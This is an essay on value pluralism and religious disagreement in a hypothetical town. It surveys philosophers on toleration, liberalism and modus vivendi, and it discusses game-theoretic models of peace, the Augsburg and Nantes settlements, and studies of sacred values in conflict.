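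According to Cosker-Rowland (2017), many philosophers hold that we must revise a belief when someone we should regard as a peer rejects it. This requirement seems to threaten almost every moral conviction in the town. Elga denies in *Reflection and Disagreement* that his view requires people to suspend judgement about everything their clever friends dispute. People who disagree about abortion, for instance, usually also disagree about many related questions, so each already thinks the other unreliable on the subject and has no reason to count her as a peer. The teacher and her neighbours likewise disagree about God, scripture and what childhood is for. On Elga's view, she can keep her conviction but has to give up her high opinion of their judgement on these matters.

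Thomas Kelly, another American philosopher, offered a way to keep both. In 2005 he argued that if one of two peers has weighed the evidence correctly, she may stand firm, because the evidence still supports her view. Two people can be equally reliable in general even if one of them makes a mistake on a particular occasion. Kelly later gave more weight to a peer's disagreement as evidence of one's own mistake, but he still denied that it cancels out the original evidence. He is probably right that agreeing to split the difference cannot make a badly supported belief reasonable. But his view gives the town little practical guidance, because each group will think it is the one that weighed the evidence correctly.

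Philosophers of religion had a similar debate. John Hick, a British philosopher and Christian minister, thought religious diversity should change what believers believe. He pointed out that most people follow the religion of the place where they grew up, and that no great tradition seems to produce more saints than the others. He concluded that the great religions are different human responses to one ultimate reality, which no human concept can describe as it is in itself. This would give them a rough parity of worth, and the covering value would be how well each one turns people away from self-centredness. But Hick had to reinterpret the religions to reach this conclusion. He came to treat the claim that Jesus was God incarnate as a metaphor, and the devout in the town would have to do something similar with the claim that God gave them the law.

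The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga defended *exclusivism*, here meaning the belief that one's own religion is true and whatever contradicts it is false. Critics called this arrogant, because exclusivists know that they cannot prove their beliefs to everyone who rejects them. Plantinga replied that the critics cannot prove their criticism to every exclusivist either. To the objection that exclusivists' beliefs depend on their upbringing, he replied that the same is true of religious pluralists, since a pluralist born in medieval France would probably not have been one. These replies show that the critics would fail their own standard, but they do not remove the worry that upbringing explains too much of what everyone believes.

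Plantinga also denied that exclusivists have to regard those who disagree as equally well placed. A believer may think that other people have a blind spot, or that she has received a grace they have not. This view would suit the teacher, who can think her neighbours are as clever and sincere as she is and still believe that God has shown her something they have not seen. But then she is not treating them as peers in the philosophers' sense, because she claims to have better evidence than they do.

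### Conviction without superiority

Someone who accepts that other ways of life are on a par with their own may wonder why they should keep living their own wholeheartedly. Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) ends with a remark by the economist Joseph Schumpeter, whom Berlin calls only an "admirable writer". Schumpeter held that the ability to "realise the relative validity of one's convictions" and yet "stand for them unflinchingly" distinguishes a civilised man from a barbarian.

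The American political philosopher Michael Sandel objected that Berlin comes close to relativism here. He asked, "If one's convictions are only relatively valid, why stand for them unflinchingly?" He added that if freedom is only one value among many, it is unclear what anyone can say for liberalism.

The answer to his first question depends on what "relative" means. Harper's Magazine's *Schumpeter* (2010) reproduces the original passage, which is about democracy. Schumpeter had just argued that democracy does not produce the same results everywhere, so claims about how it works make sense only for particular times and places. In that sense, a relatively valid conviction holds under certain conditions, and there is nothing strange about standing by it when those conditions are met, just as a doctor can insist on a drug that works for only one disease. Berlin used the remark to make a different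 point. He allowed that the ideal of free choice might be a late product of capitalist civilisation that later ages would barely understand, but wrote that "Principles are not less sacred because their duration cannot be guaranteed." This is right too, but a principle that may not last could still be better than its present rivals.

The philosopher Michael Lynch takes the remark to be about fallibility. In *The Notebooks of Schubert Ogden*, the theologian Schubert Ogden agrees that it means we should treat our views about what matters as open to revision. People can do this and remain committed. But the teacher could admit that she might be mistaken and still think secular life is worse, so admitting fallibility is not the same as granting parity of worth.

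The American philosopher Richard Rorty rejected Sandel's question. In *The Contingency of Community*, an essay in the London Review of Books, he argued that only platitudes can be justified to everyone, and that nobody needs courage to stand by them. In his view, people can justify the convictions that matter to them only to those who already share some of their other beliefs. Rorty thought we cannot step outside our own language and institutions to rank freedom against, say, obedience to God, and that asking whether freedom is "morally privileged" wrongly assumes we can.

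Rorty is right that a conviction can be worth defending even if some people could never be persuaded of it. But people can ask Sandel's question without stepping outside every language. A young woman who grew up among the devout and made friends in the rest of the town may understand both ways of life and want a reason to choose one. Rorty held that when people move from one moral vocabulary to another, the change has causes but no reasons that count as reasons in both, which would leave her with nothing to deliberate about.

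Raz has a better reply: people can love their own culture for what is good in it without believing it is the best, just as parents' love for their children doesn't depend on thinking them better than other people's. Someone can also be wholehearted about a craft or a language and readily admit that others are just as good. On this view, Sandel's question rests on the mistaken assumption that people must think something better than the alternatives to be devoted to it.

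The comparison with children works less well for beliefs, because the teacher thinks some of her neighbours' beliefs are false. She cannot believe that God gave the law and also grant that the opposite belief is just as true. If the value of her way of life depends on that belief, Raz's reply will not help her to grant parity of worth. Many in the majority have the same difficulty, because they think an unchosen life is always worse than a chosen one.

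Berlin had little patience with people who need more certainty than he offered. In Turin he said that those who never doubt how to live rest on "comfortable beds of dogma". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his editor Henry Hardy urged him to accept that pluralism also undermines religions that claim a monopoly on truth, but apparently did not convince him. If Hardy is right, devout followers of those religions have the same reason to reject parity of worth as to reject pluralism itself.

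### What a peaceful society could ask of its members

If a society demanded that communities judge each other's ways of life equal in worth, many people would only pretend to, since they cannot change their beliefs about the good on request. But a society does have reason to worry about contempt. Taylor thought that multinational states can break up largely because one group feels that another denies its worth, and he believed this was happening in Canada. In 1995 Quebec came within about one percentage point of voting for independence. The result does not show why people voted as they did, and Taylor himself said that few supporters of independence would accept his diagnosis. If he was even partly right, a society should encourage its members to study a way of life before they condemn it, but leave the verdict to them.

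Full parity of judgement is also too much to ask, because it might oblige believers to give up their beliefs or to rate their opponents' evidence as highly as their own. A society can more reasonably hope for what McKinnon calls *engagement*, a sincere attempt to understand why other people believe and live as they do, even while disapproving. McKinnon concedes that engagement is probably rare and difficult in politics, but adds that it may still be required. Schools can teach the habit, although no law can compel it. Engagement may also make people readier to compromise. Kappel (2017), in *How moral disagreement may ground principled moral compromise*, argues that moral disagreement can give people a principled reason to compromise, not only a tactical one.

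Parity of standing is the only one of these that a society can demand of everyone, because it mainly concerns conduct. The teacher can accept a lost vote, serve on the school board with unbelievers and treat them fairly without doubting her own beliefs about God. She can also go on saying in public that their way of life is worse. Nagel makes a related point about toleration in his London Review of Books review of Raz's *Ethics in the Public Domain*. He argues that unless toleration merely reflects the balance of power, only a strong moral conviction that it is right can justify it: "otherwise why not suppress what we don't like?"

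That conviction favors some ways of life over others. Taylor calls liberalism "a fighting creed" and thinks even a hospitable version of it has to draw lines. Believers who hold that unbelievers must never govern the faithful would have to give up that part of their religion or act against it, and they could fairly ask what entitles the rest of the town to require this.

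## Whether value pluralism supports a liberal state

Berlin thought that if there is more than one good way to live, nobody can justify forcing everyone into one of them by calling it the only right one. A *liberal state* protects freedoms such as worship, speech and association, and leaves people largely free to decide how to live. Pluralists have disagreed for decades about whether their view of value is a reason to want such a state.

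### Berlin's argument from choice

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs Berlin's argument roughly as follows:

1. Values and ways of life conflict, so people have to choose between them.
2. These choices determine what a person will be and do, so people care about them and want to make them for themselves.
3. Making such choices freely is central to being a moral agent.
4. One main reason for taking choices away from people is that they might choose wrongly.
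5. Where genuine values conflict, there may be no single right choice.
6. So people should be free to choose, as long as they respect the minimum of morality that all human beings share.

As the encyclopedia points out, step 3 does not follow from pluralism. Berlin took it from his own individualism. The devout in the town could accept that there are several ultimate values and still think that keeping the law is what makes someone a moral agent, whether or not that person ever considered breaking it.

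Step 5 removes one reason for coercion and leaves others. A town council might think both ways of life equally good and still require all the children to attend one school so that they grow up as friends. A country that makes everyone drive on the left need not think driving on the right is wrong. Berlin would object that the parents lose some liberty, and they do. But knowing that liberty and friendship between the groups are separate values does not settle how much liberty is worth giving up for that friendship.

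Berlin also defended a minimum of individual liberty by appeal to human nature, holding that to deprive people of certain basic rights is to dehumanise them. A monist could accept this defence. Berlin was inconsistent about how closely his liberalism and pluralism were related. *On Berlin's Liberal Pluralism* (Thorsen, 2004) quotes two remarks from the same book of interviews. In one, Berlin says that he believes in both but that "they are not logically connected". In the other, he says that allowing more than one valid answer to a problem "leads to liberalism and toleration".

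The American political theorist Michael Walzer suggested a looser link between pluralism and liberalism. In his view, pluralists of Berlin's kind tend to be receptive, generous and sceptical, and such people are likely to accept liberal values. This is psychologically plausible, but Machiavelli recognised that there were two moralities and does not seem to have been especially generous.

### Why not the illiberal option?

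In 1994 the political theorist George Crowder argued that pluralism gives liberals no support. He considered six values that might connect the two views, namely tolerance, freedom of choice, humanity, diversity, personal autonomy and truthfulness. For each value, a pluralist has to show first that pluralism favours it and then that it favours liberalism. Crowder thought the argument from truthfulness failed at the second step and the others at the first. He repeatedly objected that, for a pluralist, freedom of choice is only one value among many, so a ruler who prefers order or piety can always ask, "why not the illiberal option?"

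Berlin and Williams (1994), in *Pluralism and Liberalism*, replied that Crowder had confused two claims. Pluralists hold that no value wins every conflict, but not that reason has nothing to contribute to a particular conflict. Justice should often prevail over loyalty, though sometimes loyalty should prevail. A man might be right to keep quiet about his brother's unpaid parking fines and to report him for a hit-and-run. No formula ranks the two values, but reasonable people can discuss each case and may well agree.

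A liberal can therefore accept that freedom is one value among many and still show that it matters more than whatever its opponents want to sacrifice it for. Berlin and Williams added that anyone, including a liberal who has never heard of pluralism, can ask why we shouldn't choose the illiberal option. Crowder had to show that pluralists find this question especially hard to answer, and Berlin and Williams thought he had not.

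Berlin and Williams were right about that, but their reply does not show that pluralism makes the question easier. A liberal who argues case by case will cite what censors do with their power, or what happens to people who leave the official church, but a monist can cite the same facts. Berlin and Williams partly conceded this at the end of their reply, where they complained that the debate was too abstract and said that the strengths of liberalism would emerge from "social and historical reality".

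### Crowder's change of mind

Crowder began to shift his position in 1996 and by 2002 was arguing that pluralists ought to be liberals. One of his arguments, based on diversity, is that if there are many ultimate values, each has some claim on us, so a society should make room for as many of them as it can. He argues that liberal societies make more room than societies organised around a single ideal.

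Respecting many values may not mean having as many of them as possible in one place. Someone who loves music may do better to master the cello than to play six instruments badly. Diversity can also exist between communities rather than within them. Ten towns, each devoted to a different way of life, might differ more from one another than ten liberal towns that all contain much the same mixture, although each resident would see less variety. Crowder answers that pluralists should care about diversity of values more than diversity of cultures, and should want it within groups as well as between them. But the likeliest reason to want every group to be internally diverse is that individuals ought to have a range of options, which is what liberals already believe.

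Crowder's other argument is that choosing well requires *personal autonomy*, the ability to stand back from one's habits and judge for oneself. People need this ability because they have no formula for ranking goods and must weigh them in each situation. In *Value Pluralism and Communitarianism*, Crowder accepts that community is valuable in itself but argues that pluralists should also be prepared to question traditions. As Jones explains in *Crowder's Value Pluralism*, the resulting liberalism promotes autonomy instead of merely permitting it.

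This is good advice for people who face such choices, but it does not show that everyone should face them. The devout could reply that they leave hard questions to scholars who have studied the law for forty years. Crowder can answer that traditions contain conflicts too. Mercy and strictness are both values in the law, so somebody has to weigh one against the other, and telling that person to follow the tradition doesn't help. That is true, but it shows only that the scholars need good judgement, not that a ten-year-old should learn to doubt the law.

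Crowder now distinguishes three ways of drawing political conclusions from pluralism. Agonists treat politics as a permanent contest between values, an approach he rejects. Contextualists settle conflicts by appealing to the circumstances or traditions of a particular society, which he thinks is legitimate but limited. The conceptual approach, which he defended again in a 2024 handbook chapter, derives norms from the idea of pluralism itself. In *The Problem of Value Pluralism*, those norms are value diversity, personal autonomy and inclusive democracy.

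He has also qualified his conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds in his 2019 and 2025 books that pluralism justifies liberalism only under the historical conditions of modernity. This makes the view easier to believe, but it concedes a lot, because an argument that was supposed to rest on pluralism alone now also depends on facts about modern societies.

### Expressive liberty and the scripture school

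William Galston, an American political theorist, also derives a liberal state from pluralism, but his version would treat the devout quite differently. His central idea is *expressive liberty*, which his article *Parents, Government, and Children* describes as the value of being able to live by one's deepest understanding of what gives life meaning. He argues that if there are many genuine goods and no single ranking of them, the state should presume in favour of letting people live as they see fit. In *The Practice of Liberal Pluralism*, he puts the burden of proof on the state to justify restricting this liberty.

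The burden is heavy, but it can be met. In *Expressive liberty, moral pluralism, political pluralism*, Galston draws on three US Supreme Court decisions about schools. In *Meyer v. Nebraska* (1923), the Court struck down a law against teaching in foreign languages, under which Nebraska had convicted a teacher at a Lutheran school for giving a Bible class in German. In *Pierce v. Society of Sisters* (1925), it struck down an Oregon law that required nearly all children to attend public schools. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), it let Amish parents keep their children out of high school. Galston concludes that the state may require education and set a minimum content for it, but that parents have wide discretion over the rest.

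*Yoder* resembles the town's dispute. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16. As Macedo explains in *Multiculturalism and the Religious Right*, the Amish accepted grammar school, where their children learned to read and do arithmetic. They objected to the two compulsory years of high school that followed because they thought those years would undermine their community.

On Galston's view, the scripture school could keep its long hours of religious study if its pupils also learned what the law requires of everyone. The majority would have to prove that the school was doing serious damage, and showing that its pupils rarely question their faith would not be enough. Crowder's arguments support the majority's original demand. A child who will have to choose between incommensurable goods needs to know what some of them are and to practice judging them, so the town should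 press the school to teach both.

Galston doubts that children have a right to an "open future", the philosopher Joel Feinberg's idea that adults should keep a child's options open until the child can choose. He instead weighs the child's interest in developing, the state's interest in having capable citizens, and the parents' interest in raising a family by their own convictions. The legal philosopher Leslie Green, reviewing Galston's book *Liberal Pluralism* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects that leaving school yourself is different from taking someone else out of it. A mother who gives up her own education for her faith is exercising expressive liberty, but it is less clear whose liberty is at stake when she gives up her daughter's education.

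Some of Galston's case is practical. He thinks fears about illiberal groups tend to be exaggerated, as when nineteenth-century American Protestants worried that Catholic immigrants would be bad democrats. He cites research by Sidney Verba, Kay Schlozman and Henry Brady which found that the fundamentalist churches that now cause similar alarm are good places for people without much money or education to learn political skills. He also argues, in a passage quoted in The Christian Century, that children are unlikely to learn toleration if the state crams it "down the throats of their parents". A monist could accept all of these sensible reasons for the town to be patient.

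The step from pluralism to the presumption is weaker. Pluralists believe there are many genuine goods, but expressive liberty protects whatever people sincerely *think* gives life meaning, and they may be wrong. A clan that lives for vengeance has a deeply held view of what makes life worthwhile. Galston can limit what the clan does to others, but pluralism gives him no reason to presume in its favour. Baltzly (2014), in *Four Strikes for Pluralist Liberalism*, raises a difficulty for Crowder as well as Galston by asking how someone who believes in many ultimate values can make autonomy or expressive liberty the foundation of politics.

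The principle can also be hard to apply. The American Prospect's review of *Liberal Pluralism* observes that "maximum feasible accommodation" of diversity seems to favour publicly funded vouchers that parents could spend at religious schools. Galston's book takes no position on vouchers. Weinstock, in *Value Pluralism, Autonomy and Toleration*, suggests that liberalism based on autonomy and liberalism based on toleration each need to make concessions to the other. In the town, that might mean a few hours of lessons a week about other ways of life, with the devout choosing the teachers.

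### Gray, Kekes and the case against universal liberalism

The English political philosopher John Gray accepts pluralism but draws the opposite conclusion. If liberty cannot be ranked against goods such as order, piety or communal solidarity, then liberals have no general ground for putting it first. He argues that some illiberal regimes protect goods that liberal ones lose, so liberal regimes are one legitimate kind among several, and liberals should stop judging everyone else's institutions by their own. Gray thinks this damages liberalism from within, because liberal cultures depend partly on the belief that their principles hold everywhere. He proposes instead that different regimes and ways of life look for terms of peaceful coexistence.

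Gray is right that without a general ranking, more than one kind of state can be decent. But he draws conclusions about regimes too quickly from claims about values. Two lives can be on a par even though many others are worse than both, and the same could be true of governments. A dictatorship that imprisons believers and leaves everyone poor does not become legitimate because liberty and order have no common unit. Gray himself accepts some minimum standards, so the dispute is over how much they include.

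Galston also thinks, and Green agrees, that the core of what Berlin valued was freedom from imprisonment, including imprisonment in a way of life that one cannot accept. Suppose the devout governed a whole country and ran it well. Most citizens might live lives as good as any in a liberal state, but a young man who had lost his faith would have nowhere to go. This is a serious complaint against the regime, and it does not depend on ranking liberty above piety for everybody else. Gray could answer that liberal societies have misfits too, such as people who would have flourished under a shared religious law. Unlike the young man, they can usually form a community and try to live by such a law, although they cannot make the surrounding society live by it with them.

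Gray's inference has the same gap as Berlin's. If pluralism doesn't show that liberty outranks other values, it doesn't show that peace does either. A group that would rather fight than live beside blasphemy has made a terrible choice, but to explain why that choice is wrong, Gray needs to say how bad war is.

The philosopher John Kekes used the objection that freedom is only one value among many to argue for conservatism. He thought that liberals give priority to a few values, such as autonomy and equality, and that a consistent pluralist cannot do this. According to First Things' *Spiraling into Nothingness*, his *Against Liberalism* (1997) ends by suggesting that a conservative pluralism might best preserve what is worthwhile in liberalism. He wanted politics to secure the minimum that all human beings need and leave the rest to the traditions of particular societies.

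Traditions help people settle conflicts between values. A family that has always cared for its old people at home does not have to work out from scratch how to weigh duty against convenience. But the town has two traditions, and the quarrel is about which one should shape the schools. In many countries, moreover, the local tradition is now liberal. Religious conservatives do not especially welcome Kekes's pluralism either. *Which Conservatism?*, a review in First Things, objects that it reduces Christian teaching about the family to the custom of one tradition, when Christians believe it is true for everyone.

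### Whether anything political follows

Some philosophers think all these attempts fail for the same reason. Robert Talisse, an American philosopher, argues that neither Galston nor Crowder succeeds in getting from pluralism to liberalism where Berlin had failed. Richard Arneson, in *Value pluralism does not support liberalism* (2009), grants that Galston developed the argument with "exemplary clarity" but says he is simply wrong. He argues that pluralism creates no presumption in favour of liberty, so Galston did not need to worry about limiting it.

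If a life of scholarship and a life of farming are on a par, a government that pushes everyone into farming does not make anyone's life worse merely by moving them from one to the other. It does wrong if people resent it, are bad at farming, or have a right to decide for themselves. But each of those is a further claim, and each would count equally against a government that pushed everyone from one life into another *exactly equal* one.

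Arneson separates this from the question of what would happen if most people came to believe in pluralism and thought it entitled them to live by their own values. He points out that whether public order would suffer is an empirical question, which cannot be settled by philosophical argument.

Pluralism still matters politically. Governments have often defended persecution by claiming that only one way of life has any worth, and if pluralism is true, that defence fails. A secular council likewise could not justify closing the scripture school by claiming that an unchosen life is worthless. Pluralism can therefore undermine some arguments for coercion, but it cannot provide an argument for liberalism.

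### A state that takes sides

Even if Crowder or Galston could close the gap, Larmore would object to a state that rested on their argument, because many of its citizens think pluralism is false. He argues that principles of political association are coercive, so they should be justifiable to everyone they bind, an idea he considers distinctively modern. Larmore writes that they should therefore rest on "a core, minimal morality which reasonable people can share", despite their different religions. Value pluralism is not part of that core, and, as Johannsen notes, Larmore gives it no role in justifying a liberal state. The devout might accept the council's protection and still resent being told that their worship serves only one of many ultimate goods.

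Crowder's answer, in *Isaiah Berlin in the Twenty-First Century* (2025), is to hope that religious citizens will adopt an "interfaith" outlook, keeping their own religion while finding real value in others. The political scientist Steven B. Smith, in *Isaiah Berlin's legacy* (Dublin Review of Books, 2026), thinks this is too much to ask, and wonders whether a devout Muslim must find value in an atheist's mockery. He also thinks the outlook offers believers too little, because it dilutes the faith they care about. Some believers already hold this outlook, but a state that required it of the rest would do what Larmore fears.

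Smith would prefer to treat pluralism as a "second order" belief, a framework within which conflicting beliefs can coexist. This avoids the insult by changing the doctrine. The claim that there are several ultimate values contradicts anyone who thinks there is only one, whether it is a first- or second-order belief. A framework that all sides could accept would have to leave open how many ultimate values there are, which would make it closer to what Larmore wants than to what Berlin believed.

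Larmore's own principle is open to dispute. A believer who thinks that law exists to carry out God's will sees no need to justify it to unbelievers, and a state that insists on such justification takes sides against him. But it takes sides against fewer people than a state based on value pluralism would, since a monist who is certain about the good can still think that others deserve reasons they could accept.

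He objects to pluralism as the official basis of the state, but his objection leaves citizens free to be liberals for pluralist reasons. Berlin and Williams had remarked that "a good cause can have more than one friend". One voter in the town might support freedom of worship because she thinks there are many good lives, while her neighbour supports it because God does not want forced prayers. They can vote for the same law without settling who is right, and Rawls built his later theory of the state on this possibility.

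## Peace as a bargain between groups

Voters who support freedom of worship for different reasons at least agree that it is right. The two groups in the town might share no such belief and still leave each other's schools alone, because each expects to lose more from a fight than it could gain. Philosophers use *modus vivendi*, Latin for "way of living", to mean terms of coexistence that each side accepts because of the balance of power and its own interests.

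Suppose each group runs its own schools, the council funds them per pupil, and neither side uses a council majority to close the other's. The secular majority gives up the chance to show devout children how other people live, and the devout give up the hope that all the town's children will learn the law. Neither group thinks this is the right outcome, but each complies because it expects a breach to restart the fight. The bargain could break down if one side comes to think it would win that fight, stops caring about the long term, or suspects that the other is about to break the terms.

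### Gray's return to Hobbes

In *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), Gray proposes that people with different ways of life should seek terms of coexistence. He presents this as a second liberal tradition, distinct from the one he finds in Locke and Rawls, which tries to identify a single regime that all rational people could accept. Bacon's *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2010) quotes his view that it is "better to step back from Kant to Hobbes".

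Hobbes argued that people with no common power over them are equal enough to be dangerous to one another, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with allies. Fear of death and the desire for a comfortable life therefore incline them to peace, and reason suggests "convenient Articles of Peace" on which they might agree. *Can Modus Vivendi Save Liberalism from Moralism?* (Rossi, 2017) shows that Gray uses almost the same phrase for human rights. On this view, rights are conventions that groups with conflicting values have reason to accept, and different societies can settle on different ones.

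The minimum that Gray sets for every regime includes protecting people from torture. Newey (2001), in *How do you like your liberalism*, thinks Gray has trouble either keeping this minimum or dropping it. If no general ranking of goods exists, it is unclear why any particular good should be compulsory everywhere. Bacon similarly argues that Gray keeps some of the universalism he set out to reject. But if Gray drops the minimum, Newey writes, "What remains is not a face, but a skull." Gray's liberalism would then require only peace, which a regime can achieve by terror.

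Bargaining alone could secure some of Gray's minimum, because a group whose members would face torture under a settlement has little to lose by fighting. But the stronger side then has a reason to spare only groups that can fight back. A sect of forty families with no allies has nothing to bargain with, so Gray needs the minimum as a separate moral commitment.

A bargain also needs parties. A Hoover Institution review of the book criticizes Gray for using "way of life" to mean two different things. Some of his examples are occupations, such as soldier and monk, which people already combine peacefully in any liberal society. Elsewhere he says that a way of life must have many members, last for generations and exclude some people. Only groups of this second kind can make a bargain, and they need leaders who can speak for the members and get them to comply. Gray also discusses a woman from an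 immigrant family who must choose between an arranged marriage and a Western courtship. A truce between her two communities would not settle which practice she should follow, and the elders who negotiated it might bargain away her choice.

### When toleration pays

Hobbes thought that agreements without a sovereign to enforce them are only words. He also saw that someone who breaks agreements cannot expect others to accept him as an ally again, and game theorists have built on this second idea. Suppose that every year each group in the town decides whether to tolerate the other's schools or try to suppress them. The first number in each cell is the year's value to the devout, and the second is its value to the majority.

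| | Majority tolerates | Majority suppresses |
|---|---|---|
| **Devout tolerate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Devout suppress** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the groups met only once, each would do better to suppress, whatever the other did. It would get 5 instead of 3 against a tolerant rival, and 1 instead of 0 against a hostile one. Both would therefore suppress and get 1, although both would have got 3 if they had tolerated each other.

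But the groups meet every year. Let the *discount factor*, δ, be the weight a group puts on next year compared with this year, so that at δ = 0.5 a benefit next year counts for half as much as the same benefit now. Suppose also that one attack ends toleration for good. A group that always tolerates gets 3 every year, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A group that attacks gets 5 this year and 1 in every later year, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Toleration is at least as good when

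3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ ≥ 0.5.

An attacker gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later year. At δ = 0.5, all the later years together count as much as the present one, so the gain and the loss cancel.

If the majority grows stronger and expects 2.5 a year from open conflict instead of 1, an attack still gains it 2 but loses it only 0.5 in each later year, so the threshold rises to 0.8. In general, a group that expects *p* a year from open conflict needs a discount factor of at least 2/(5 − *p*). Once *p* is above 3, the group does better in open conflict than under toleration, so no amount of patience will make it keep the terms.

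When power shifts, the weaker side can sometimes save a modus vivendi by renegotiating it to offer the stronger side more. If the devout accept terms worth 3.5 to the majority and 2.5 to themselves, the majority's threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.6. A majority with a discount factor of 0.7 would break the old terms but keep the new ones. The devout will also keep the new terms if fighting is now worth only 0.5 to them and their own discount factor is at least 0.56.

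The model shows only that peace is possible. If each group expects the other to attack every year, each group's best response is to attack, and the fighting can continue forever. Permanent retaliation is also dangerous in a real town, where one drunk teenager with a brick could end the peace. With milder punishments, peace can survive such incidents, but groups also have less to lose by attacking deliberately.

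### Shifting power and stakes that cannot be divided

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the American political scientist James Fearon asked why rational groups ever fight if concessions can secure peace. Suppose two sides dispute a territory worth 1, the first has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and war would cost each side 0.1. The first side can expect 0.5 from fighting and the second 0.3. Any division that gives the first side between 0.5 and 0.7 is therefore better for both than war.

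Fearon gave three reasons why the two sides might still fail to agree. Each side may know things about its own strength that the other does not, and have an incentive to bluff. The balance of power between them may shift, and what they are fighting over may be impossible to divide.

When power is shifting, the rising side may sincerely promise to keep today's terms, but the declining side cannot hold it to that promise once the balance has shifted. The declining side may therefore attack while it still has a chance. Suppose that each year there is a one-in-five chance that the majority will become too strong to restrain, and that the two groups will then fight regardless of what they did before. The devout must multiply their discount factor by 0.8, the chance that the peace can last another year. A factor of 0.6 falls to 0.48, just below the threshold, so they do better to strike first.

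If the territory in Fearon's example could not be divided, one side would get nothing and would prefer to fight. Fearon doubted that many stakes are really indivisible, because the winner can usually pay the loser or give way on something else. The sides can also take turns or draw lots. The town could divide the school day, for instance, or give the devout a bigger building in return for some science lessons. Such bargains depend on people being willing to accept something else in exchange for what they care about.

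### Augsburg and Nantes

The Peace of Augsburg let the princes of the Holy Roman Empire choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for their territories, and allowed subjects who disagreed to sell their property and leave. Catholics gave up restoring religious unity by force. One clause, which the Lutherans never accepted, required a bishop who converted to give up the lands he ruled.

The peace held for 63 years, and it came under strain in the ways Fearon's account would predict. In 1583 the archbishop of Cologne, who had become a Protestant, tried to keep his principality. Cologne had one of the seven votes that elected the emperor, and it would have given the Protestants a majority of four. The two sides could not share a single vote, and Bavarian and Spanish troops drove the archbishop out. Meanwhile, several princes became Calvinists, whom the peace did not cover, so a growing party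 had little reason to defend its terms. By 1609 the two sides had formed rival military alliances, and a revolt in Bohemia in 1618 began the Thirty Years' War. Dynastic ambition and quarrels over the emperor's powers also drove that war, so the flaws of the religious peace explain only part of it.

The treaties that ended the war in 1648 corrected some of these flaws. They gave Calvinists legal protection and generally fixed church property and rights of worship as they had stood in 1624. They also stopped either side from outvoting the other on religious questions in the imperial assembly. A side that won new members or princes therefore had less to gain from reopening the settlement.

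Henry IV of France issued the Edict of Nantes in 1598 after more than thirty years of intermittent civil war. Protestants had to let Catholic worship return to the towns they controlled. In exchange they could worship in specified places, hold public office and, for a limited period, keep garrisons in dozens of fortified towns. The garrisons made it harder for the crown to break its word. But Louis XIII defeated the Protestants in the 1620s, and the peace of 1629 let them keep their worship but not their troops. From then on the edict fitted Forst's permission conception better than a bargain between armed rivals. Louis XIV revoked it in 1685, and some 200,000 Protestants fled.

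The simple game does not explain why the crown waited 56 years after disarming the Protestants to end toleration. For much of that time France was fighting the Catholic Habsburgs and needed Protestant allies abroad. French Protestants had also largely stayed loyal during the Fronde, the civil wars of 1648–53. Toleration therefore gave the crown more than peace at home. A modus vivendi can outlast the balance of power that produced it, but a group is not very safe when its toleration depends on another party's foreign policy.

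### When a better offer makes things worse

Bolton (2024) argues in *Security, Society, and the Perennial Struggles over the Sacred* that the sacred still matters in modern politics. He questions international relations scholars' tendency to treat the wars of religion as the irrational prelude to a world of pragmatic secular states. If he is right, bargaining may fail today for reasons that the payoffs in the town's table don't include.

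Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested this with 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or its ally Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed the compromises in question. The researchers counted an issue as *sacred* to those who rejected any trade-off over it for peace, however great the benefit to their people. They found that 46 per cent of the settlers held the land sacred, 54 per cent of the students held both Jerusalem and the refugees' right to return to their former homes sacred, and roughly 80 per cent of the refugees held the right of return sacred.

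The researchers then showed each participant one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. In the basic version from one experiment with settlers, Israel would give up 99 per cent of the West Bank and absorb no refugees, and there would be a Palestinian state alongside Israel. The second version added a billion dollars a year from the United States for a hundred years. The third left out the money, but the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which was sacred to them.

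The material incentive reduced anger and support for violent resistance among people who opposed the compromise but did not hold the issue sacred, and increased both among those who held it sacred. Students reacted the same way when the deal offered each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years in exchange for giving up sovereignty over East Jerusalem. Some versions offered a life free from violence instead of money, and this also backfired.

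Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on people with sacred values. When Israel made one, the odds of intense anger and disgust among the students fell by about half, as did the odds that refugees would feel joy at hearing of a suicide attack. When the Palestinians made one, the odds of strong support for violence among settlers fell to about a quarter. These concessions required the other side to give something up but didn't change what the participants would get. The settlers' deal, for instance, already kept all refugees out of Israel. The concessions also didn't make people noticeably more confident that the deal would work, so they do not seem to have succeeded by making the other side look more trustworthy.

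We could count the insult of being offered money as a loss in the bargaining model, but the value of a deal would then depend on how someone proposed it as well as on what it contained, and nobody could fill in the table before the talks began. The results are also a problem for Fearon's remedy, since a side payment is what enraged these participants. The town council might do better to offer the devout nothing than to offer them a new gymnasium for dropping an hour of scripture. A public apology for having once called their school backward would cost less than the gymnasium and might achieve more.

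But the deals were hypothetical, and angry survey answers do not show how people would vote or whether they would turn to violence. Psychologists who had studied American students called such values "pseudo-sacred", because people would trade them when enough was at stake, for example to save many lives. Atran (2025), in *What Sustains Wars*, replies that people in real conflicts do fight, die and sacrifice their families for sacred values. He adds that some participants in his research refused real money to write "I don't believe in God" on a piece of paper, even though nobody would know and they could burn it afterwards. This is good evidence that people will not trade away some commitments, but it does not show that those commitments can never change.

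Later studies give a mixed picture. In *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (2010), Dehghani, Atran and colleagues asked 1,418 Iranians online about a deal to end the country's nuclear energy programme. Among the 14 per cent who held the programme sacred, adding $40 billion or a threat of sanctions to the deal lowered approval and raised the anger they expected from other Iranians. In a second experiment, with 579 people, the deal concerned nuclear weapons, and neither addition made a difference. Only 75 of them held the issue sacred, however, and a direct comparison of the two experiments did not establish that responses to the two deals differ. Three of the four researchers behind the 2007 study also worked on this one, so it is not an independent replication.

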